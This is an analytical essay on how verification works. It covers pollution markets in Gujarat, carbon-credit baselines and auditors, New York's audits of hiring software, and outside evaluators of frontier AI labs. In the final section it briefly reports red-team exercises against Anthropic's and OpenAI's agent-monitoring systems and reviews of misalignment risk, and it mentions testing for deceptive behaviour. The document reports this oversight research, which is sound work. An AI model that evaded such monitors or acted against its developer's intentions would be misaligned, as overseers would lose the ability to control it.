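A regulator can rely less on auditors if an instrument measures the pollution continuously. The best-known example is the Acid Rain Program, the American market for sulphur dioxide from power plants. As in California's carbon market, companies need allowances for what they emit. Plants must measure their emissions with continuous monitors or an alternative approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to an agency filing on omb.report.

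If a plant emits more than its allowances cover, the law requires EPA to deduct the excess tonnage from the plant's allowances for a later year (govinfo has the text). The owner also pays a cash penalty under EPA's *40 CFR Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2015), and the penalty rises with inflation. Neither requires proof that the owner intended to cheat. Because the monitors could be wrong, EPA also runs programmes that check the calibration gases and the competence of the people who test chimneys.

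Economists generally regard the American market as a success, but the effect of such markets is hard to measure because the plants inside them usually differ from those outside. A trial in Surat solved this problem because the plants that joined the market were chosen at random.

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the Surat trial, studied what happened when factories sent readings from continuous monitors to the regulator. Each week, the worst performers received automatic texts and emails. If a plant stayed among them, the regulator sent a letter, then called a meeting, and after four weeks inspected the plant. But the regulator could legally punish a plant only on the basis of a sample an inspector had taken in person, not the monitor's data. The researchers found no difference in emissions between plants that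 reported their data and those that did not. Plants in the comparison group were also installing monitors, which may have hidden a small effect.

The regulator then added a market with fines. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 large coal-burning plants, all of which had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 162 of them to a market for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys. The trial ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a break for the Covid lockdown.

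Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest. Plants also had to deposit a bond in advance, 200,000 rupees in most cases. After each period of four to six weeks, they had another week to buy any permits they lacked. The regulator then took the fine out of the bond:

**fine = (kilograms emitted − permits held) × 200 rupees**

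In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held only 1,456 permits. It was 3,260 permits short, so it owed 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The plant had also failed to post its bond, and the regulator closed it for two weeks.

The designers also anticipated that plants might switch off their monitors. The regulator replaced missing data with emissions estimates that rose with the share of data missing, so a plant that hid its emissions had to buy more permits. After the lockdown, this rule produced high estimates for plants that had not been operating, and officials had to recognise the errors and correct them by granting extra permits.

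Plants in the market held enough permits in 99% of cases, or 97% without those corrections. Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants had met the ordinary pollution limits. These two percentages measure compliance with different rules, so the emissions comparison is better evidence. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than plants outside it. Part of that reduction came from a tight cap, which the regulator lowered from 280 to 170 tonnes a month, rather than from better verification.

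In one of the two Surat trials, sending accurate data to a regulator that could not use it to fine anyone had no detectable effect, while in the other, a market with penalties fixed in advance did have one. Gujarat is now setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### Baselines that the developer does not choose

No monitor can measure a carbon project's baseline, but registries can stop developers from choosing it. At Kariba and elsewhere, developers could pick a favourable forecast from many permitted ones. Verra now prevents this in two ways.

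One of them uses real forests for comparison. Under a Verra methodology called VM0045, the baseline comes from plots in a national forest inventory that resemble the project's land. Surveyors measure these plots repeatedly, and the baseline changes with them. In simplified form:

**credits = carbon gained on the project's land − carbon gained on the matched plots**

Suppose a project's forest gains 9 tonnes per acre over five years while the matched plots gain 6, so the owner earns 3 credits per acre. If timber prices had collapsed and owners everywhere had logged less, the matched plots might have gained 8 tonnes, and the owner would earn 1 credit per acre. Under a fixed forecast that didn't anticipate the collapse, the owner would have earned credits for growth that the collapse caused.

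The method can still credit projects that aren't additional. Owners who never intended to log have the most to gain from enrolling, since the credits cost them nothing. If some owners of the matched plots do log, the project earns credits for a difference that would have existed anyway. Matching on tree species, age and location can't detect what an owner was planning. The dispute over West's studies also showed that results can depend heavily on the choice of comparison plots, so the registry would have to set the matching procedure before anyone sees the results.

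The design has hardly been in use long enough to judge. In December 2025, Verra (2025) announced the first credits under the current version of VM0045 to carry the Integrity Council's quality label. The 18,326 credits came from a project for family-owned forests in the central Appalachians and were less than a thousandth of the number Verra had issued to Kariba.

Under its new methodology, VM0048, Verra itself sets the baseline for projects that prevent deforestation. It starts with an estimate of all the unplanned deforestation in a jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, then uses a risk map to divide this total among the jurisdiction's forests according to how likely people are to clear them. Outside specialists supply the data, and independent reviewers check it. Verra requires every project under the methodology to use the maps.

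This removes the choices that inflated the older baselines. It also limits what projects can claim collectively. If a state expects to lose 10,000 hectares a year, its projects' combined baselines cannot exceed that amount. Under the older methodologies, each developer made a separate forecast, and nobody had to check whether the forecasts added up to a plausible total.

But the baselines are still forecasts, and an error in the map now affects every project in the area. California's regional averages also came from a public body with no stake in any project, yet landowners profited by enrolling forests that the averages undervalued. Developers could look for places where Verra's map overstates the risk of deforestation. Verra, unlike CARB, also has a financial interest in the result. Regularly comparing the map with actual deforestation in forests without a project, and publishing the results,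 would be a useful safeguard.

Progress has been slow. Verra released VM0048 in late 2023 and in May 2025 postponed the final maps to improve their quality, according to Fastmarkets' *Verra delays crucial VM0048 baselines*. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* reported in April 2026 that the first credits were about to be issued. Some countries were still waiting for their maps; Guatemala's were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*.

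### Auditors hired by the registry

The registry Isometric certifies projects that remove carbon from the air. It hires the auditors itself, which makes it the carbon market's closest equivalent to the Gujarat system. Its rules bar any organisation that helped develop a project from auditing it, according to the *Isometric Application Report* (2024), prepared for ICROA, an industry body that endorses crediting programmes.

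The money originally came from buyers, who paid a fee that did not depend on how many credits Isometric issued. Isometric's *Aligning incentives* points out that if a project failed, buyers would still pay the fee but not the much higher price of the missing credits. A later account by Isometric describes one fixed fee per order, which also covers the auditors.

Isometric now lists a verification fee that falls with volume, to $2.25 in the band from 300,001 to 350,000 certificates and $2.00 above that. The discount depends on how many certificates the supplier received in the previous calendar year. The fee still includes the cost of the auditors, so developers have no direct influence over them. But the prices appear to be per tonne. If Isometric charges for credits issued rather than credits ordered, it earns more by issuing more, which is the incentive it set out to remove.

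Even with a fixed fee, the arrangement would differ from Gujarat's, where researchers assigned auditors at random and had a second team repeat the measurements. An auditor who depends on Isometric for work has a reason to please Isometric. Isometric also has some freedom over which auditors it accepts. ICROA's *Isometric Application Report* (2026) notes that auditors can qualify by having the skills a protocol requires and following a general auditing guideline "or other relevant standards".

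Isometric's model is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared its auditors' error rate with that of auditors paid by developers. Such a comparison would have to account for project type. Some kinds of carbon removal are easier to measure than avoided deforestation, so Isometric's auditors might make fewer mistakes regardless of who paid them.

### Ratings agencies and the quality label

Ratings agencies assess projects after an auditor has approved them, and sell their reports to prospective buyers. Some evidence from finance suggests that it matters who pays for a rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

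Carbon rating agencies have had some success. Two years before Verra suspended the Kariba project, Sylvera concluded that the project exaggerated future deforestation. But a buyer who consults several agencies may get contradictory ratings. In 2023 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned a comparison of BeZero, Calyx Global, Renoster and Sylvera. Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims* reports that one Amazon forest protection project received a top rating (Tier 1) from Sylvera, a C from BeZero and a D from Calyx. Sylvera responded that the company was only three years old.

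The comparison covered ratings of only three projects, so it can't show how often the agencies disagree, and they may have improved since. Perspectives Climate Group (2023), the consultancy that did the work, found that the market has no generally accepted, detailed definition of a good credit, which is a harder problem to fix. Two agencies can therefore study the same documents carefully and weigh the risks differently. When they disagree, developers can advertise the better rating.

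S&P Global's *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025) reports that market participants see a high rating as a prerequisite for carbon removal projects, and that ratings affect prices. Developers therefore have a growing interest in how their projects are rated, even where buyers pay for the report. If agencies come to depend on developers for income or information, they could face the same pressure as auditors.

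The Integrity Council (ICVCM) tries to supply the missing definition. Its Core Carbon Principles set minimum criteria, and credits can carry its label if they come from a methodology it has approved. Approved methodologies include VM0045 and VM0047, which covers tree planting. In April 2026, Verra approved the first 230,120 credits under VM0047, for a project in Brazil.

Reviewing methodologies addresses a weakness that auditors cannot. A careful reviewer might have noticed that California's averages combined wet forests with dry ones. But approval does not show that a developer applied the methodology cautiously or reported true data, so a label on C-Quest's methodology would not have exposed the false survey forms. The newer forest methodologies have not had the label long enough for anyone to check whether labelled credits are better.

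### What each design needs

The table sorts the designs by how well researchers have tested them. "Disappointing" describes how a design performs on its own. Several designs with that label could still be useful as part of a package.

| Evidence | Design | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to work | Random assignment, fixed pay, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses | A quantity that a second team can measure, a fee that covers the work, and a regulator that acts on bad results |
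| Shown to work | Continuous monitors with automatic fines | A reliable instrument, outside calibration, a penalty for missing data, and legal power to fine |
| Plausible, little tested | Baselines from matched plots | Enough similar land without a project, and a matching procedure fixed in advance |
| Plausible, little tested | Baselines set by the registry | Good regional data, and later checks against actual deforestation |
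| Plausible, little tested | Auditors hired by the registry | Income that does not depend on credits issued, and repeat checks |
| Plausible, little tested | Integrity Council label | Separate checks on how each project applies the methodology |
| Disappointing | Monitors without penalties | Legal power to act on the data |
| Disappointing | Auditor licensing and rotation without repeat measurements | Someone who checks the auditors' readings |
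| Disappointing | Buyer-paid ratings | An agreed definition of quality |

Licensing and rotation belong in the last group because Gujarat's old system had both and still had a false-compliance rate of 29%. Verra and California also rely on them. Nobody has measured how Gujarat's auditors would have behaved without them, so they may do some good, but they clearly did not make the audits reliable.

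Both designs that researchers have shown to work verify physical quantities. In an AI audit, a second team could rerun a test for dangerous abilities if the developer gave it the same version of the model and the same tools, but it could not use this method to check a judgement about what criminals would have managed without the model.

One repeat measurement in Gujarat could not prove that an auditor had lied, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day. The researchers therefore judged each auditor by the average difference between its readings and the repeat measurements, taken over many readings at many plants. An AI auditor may examine only a few companies a year. A regulator copying this method would have to repeat many small tests within each audit to tell whether an auditor was careless or just unlucky.

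## New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI. As with carbon credits, the party under review finds and pays its own auditor. The law also doesn't provide for unannounced repeat measurements like those in Gujarat.

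### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

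The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then compares the groups:

**impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group**

If a tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.6 if it publishes the figure, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws. Illinois has gone further by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

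Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43. The city's rules require the auditor to report the 0.92 but don't require the 0.43. California's forest auditors were in a similar position when they correctly applied averages that mixed wet forests with dry ones.

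### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

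Nobody outside these companies knows how many of them the law covers, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters say they use it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

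Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations when an outsider finds nothing.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
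| It has an audit but decided not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing low ratios in two demographic categories, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

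Withholding a bad audit result can make financial sense for an employer. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, job posting or applicant. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

In the carbon market, a developer needs an auditor's approval before it can sell credits, and the result was too many approvals. An employer in New York, however, has little to gain from an audit and can often avoid one by deciding that its recruiters don't rely on the software enough for the law to apply. This seems to have led to too few audits, though null compliance makes it impossible to say how many are missing.

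### Auditors and their clients

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. Some interviewees blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but there is no accreditation, so almost anyone else can do the work. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some companies did early audits in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent.

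Several auditors also sold their clients other services, such as advice on reducing bias or preparing for an audit. Two said this work was more lucrative than the audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, and the Integrity Council's working group wants similar limits for carbon auditors. One interviewee, however, said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit.

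The interviews contain more evidence that auditors depend on their clients than that clients demand a particular number. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data. The same auditor said it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's dataset "that would give stellar results", but that the firm would never do so. Auditors who did this would be unlikely to admit it in an interview, and Groves and colleagues could speak only to those who accepted an invitation. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the audit discloses this.

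Auditors often found it harder to get the data than to analyse it. Most employers rent their software from vendors, which have no duties under the law, so auditors had to persuade them to hand over records. Confidentiality agreements sometimes made this harder. One auditor's client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half of them were women.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of results, covering 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study by Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386, but it counted individual ratios rather than audits. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. Small groups can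 also fall below 0.8 by chance. The larger collection shows that many employers publish unflattering figures, which weakens the suspicion that they post only good results, but it can't show how much worse the unpublished audits are.

Data quality is a bigger problem than the ratios themselves. If an employer has too few records of real applicants, the rules allow the auditor to use test data, and 16% of the audit reports did. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random-number function. Such scores favour no group by design, so they can't show whether the hiring tool is biased.

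The rules also let employers pool their records with those of other companies that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, and thought it likely that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published figures from the same underlying analyses. A job applicant usually can't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

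In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45 / 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool had instead selected all 50 of these women, the ratio would be 1.27.

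Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. Under the extreme assumption that every unknown applicant belonged to the same group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

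### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to its 311 hotline, 75% never reached the right department. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, because they can't tell whether an employer's tool falls under the law. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later. Neither fact is good evidence that employers were obeying the law.

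The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Several of these could belong to the same company, so the 17 do not give a failure rate, but the gap between the two counts is hard to excuse. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the department doesn't need that power to read public documents carefully. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

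The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help officials judge whether recruiters treat a tool's score as a minor factor. None of the commitments DLA Piper lists would have officials recalculate an auditor's figures from the applicants' records.

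The department has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department also has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. These predictions deserve some caution because law firms and auditors benefit when employers worry about enforcement, but the extra staff and money address a real weakness.

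### An easier subject than catastrophic risk

New York's system shares several weaknesses with the carbon market: clients choose their auditors, the criteria are narrow, and the authority barely checked the results. But a good impact ratio gives the employer nothing to sell, and the city, unlike Verra, doesn't earn more when the numbers are higher. Avoiding the registry's conflict of interest was evidently not enough to produce careful oversight.

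The audits also don't need the kind of baseline that misled buyers of forest credits. When the auditor uses real data, both selection rates in an impact ratio describe how the tool treated actual applicants. A forecast is needed only to judge whether applicants would do better without the software. Wright and colleagues point out that employers don't have to publish figures on bias among human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.6 can't tell whether a person would have been fairer.

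Hiring bias is relatively easy to audit because a large employer's tool may make thousands of decisions a year, and an auditor can count them. No comparable record exists for catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, so auditors have to rely on indirect tests and on arguments about what the results mean. Regulators should be worried that New York had so much trouble with the easier task.

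Part of that trouble may not carry over to frontier AI. New York has many thousands of employers, and each can decide for itself whether the law applies. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and regulators know who they are. If a law defines its scope by training compute, a developer also has less room to claim exemption than an employer who says its recruiters make their own decisions.

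## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Most organisations that examine frontier AI companies can do so only if the company gives them access. The best documented is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews companies' own risk reports. In November 2026 METR criticised public statements by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about the speed of its research. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

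### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include foundations such as Pew and Packard, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies let it use their models for free. In the six months to August 2026, it secured about $71 million in commitments, according to METR's *Updates*.

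A carbon auditor who refuses credits may lose the client's fees, a risk METR avoids by not charging any. But donors who fund research into catastrophic risks may be more impressed by an evaluator that finds such risks. Donations could hardly pay for audits of thousands of carbon projects, but there are so few frontier developers that $71 million can pay for much of the work of evaluating them.

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, started with philanthropic grants. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

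Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a difficult case under this rule because it also earns money helping businesses adopt Claude, through a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. That income may be small for a firm of Accenture's size, but it resembles the side business that the Integrity Council's working group wants to restrict among carbon auditors.

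### FrontierMath, a test funded by a company that took it

FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, is a clear case of an AI company paying for a test of its own model. The research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved around 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. A month later, after criticism online, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

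Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding earlier, and admitted it should have pushed harder for permission. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of them. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version and may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

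Epoch has since published who owns the problems, and it withholds the solutions to some of them from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, outsiders would have reason to distrust the score. Readers would have known about the conflict of interest if Epoch had disclosed it promptly, but they can check whether it affected the result only because Epoch withholds some solutions.

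### What evaluators see and who edits their reports

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and the company decides how much to give. Evaluators usually have little time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, worked together on another three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

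Companies' control over publication has varied more than the time they allow for evaluations. METR employee Lucas Sato has listed what METR left out of its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms for a review of how Anthropic assesses the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions. Under the latest arrangement, Anthropic gives METR staff equipment and desks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

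| METR's work | Access | Company's power over the text | What METR had to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, 2025 | Testing of the model | Review before publication | Details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, background on an interim report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto, or redaction of any part | Nothing |
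| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Redaction of certain sensitive findings | Not yet known |

Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review, though METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft. Anthropic removed far more from the November study using its power to redact, which sounds milder than a veto. This is probably because the November study relied on internal data, much of it secret, while the October review covered a single report and had little secret material to quote. Deeper access therefore helps the evaluator more than the reader, who cannot see what was redacted.

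Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the GPT-5 report, because METR had not intended it as robust formal oversight. That argument weakens as companies and governments come to treat such reports as oversight. When Anthropic announced METR's new access, it reminded readers that it had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

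From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The staff held about 15 interviews and received no payment from Anthropic.

Anthropic gave METR data on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records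 for their scores.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared two growth rates:

**acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025**

The answer was 1.9, so the last year brought roughly as much progress as two earlier years. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

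After also considering unpublished evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, omitting both the range and the limitation to well-specified tasks. Carbon credits lose information in the same way, since each one represents a full tonne however uncertain the estimate behind it.

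The estimate also depends on a baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the later increase looks larger than it is. METR listed this among the reasons it could be wrong.

The cause of the increase is even harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, but nobody can observe that figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, which is the kind of claim that can be checked against company records. Weighing the remaining causes was a matter of judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

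### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had covered the same question in its August 2026 risk report. Brinsa compares the public and private versions. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up behind one of the company's main indicators, and got 1.97. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

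The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it if progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

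Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. An auditor who checked only whether the private figures supported it could have approved it, just as carbon auditors approved baselines that were high but permitted. METR asked whether the sentence gave readers a fair idea of what the company believed, which is closer to what buyers of carbon credits thought their auditors were checking.

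This was METR's second criticism of the company's reasoning on the subject in six months. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards. One case can't show that evaluators can always criticise a company without losing access, and METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

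In early November, Anthropic said in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, giving a personal opinion rather than METR's, concluded from METR's study that the company had already crossed it.

Anthropic's interest in the number was also more mixed than that of a carbon developer, who earns more whenever the claimed benefit rises. Rapid progress may please an AI company's investors, but a figure of two or more also matters under the company's own safety policy.

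### Evidence that readers cannot check

The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as aiming to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

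The reason is plausible, because a rival would like to know what is and isn't holding Anthropic's research back. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference. METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, while buyers of Verra-certified credits had no comparable information about C-Quest's survey forms.

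METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another honest and competent evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. Outsiders cannot recalculate METR's central judgement the way researchers recalculated the baselines of forest projects.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, tried to work out whether the public numbers fit together. Her calculation treats AI capabilities as the product of training compute and of discoveries that make compute go further. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, discoveries have to come perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Discoveries in turn need researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, then:

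**speed-up in labour = (speed-up in discoveries)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times**

Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but the calculation depends on a very simple model, and the polls were emoji votes on an office messaging service, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The match also does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for believing it did had been redacted.

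Besides its control over the text, Anthropic could remove questions from the study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. Compute use is largely a matter of records, so this should have been one of the easier claims to verify. Dropping the check doesn't show that the numbers were bad.

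METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Two months earlier, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

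The November review weakens the charge of closeness because METR criticised Anthropic in public. It does not refute the charge, because unconscious bias, which experiments have found in financial auditors, could have softened the criticism. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. METR could not overrule a redaction, require Anthropic to restore the dropped check or make it correct its August report.

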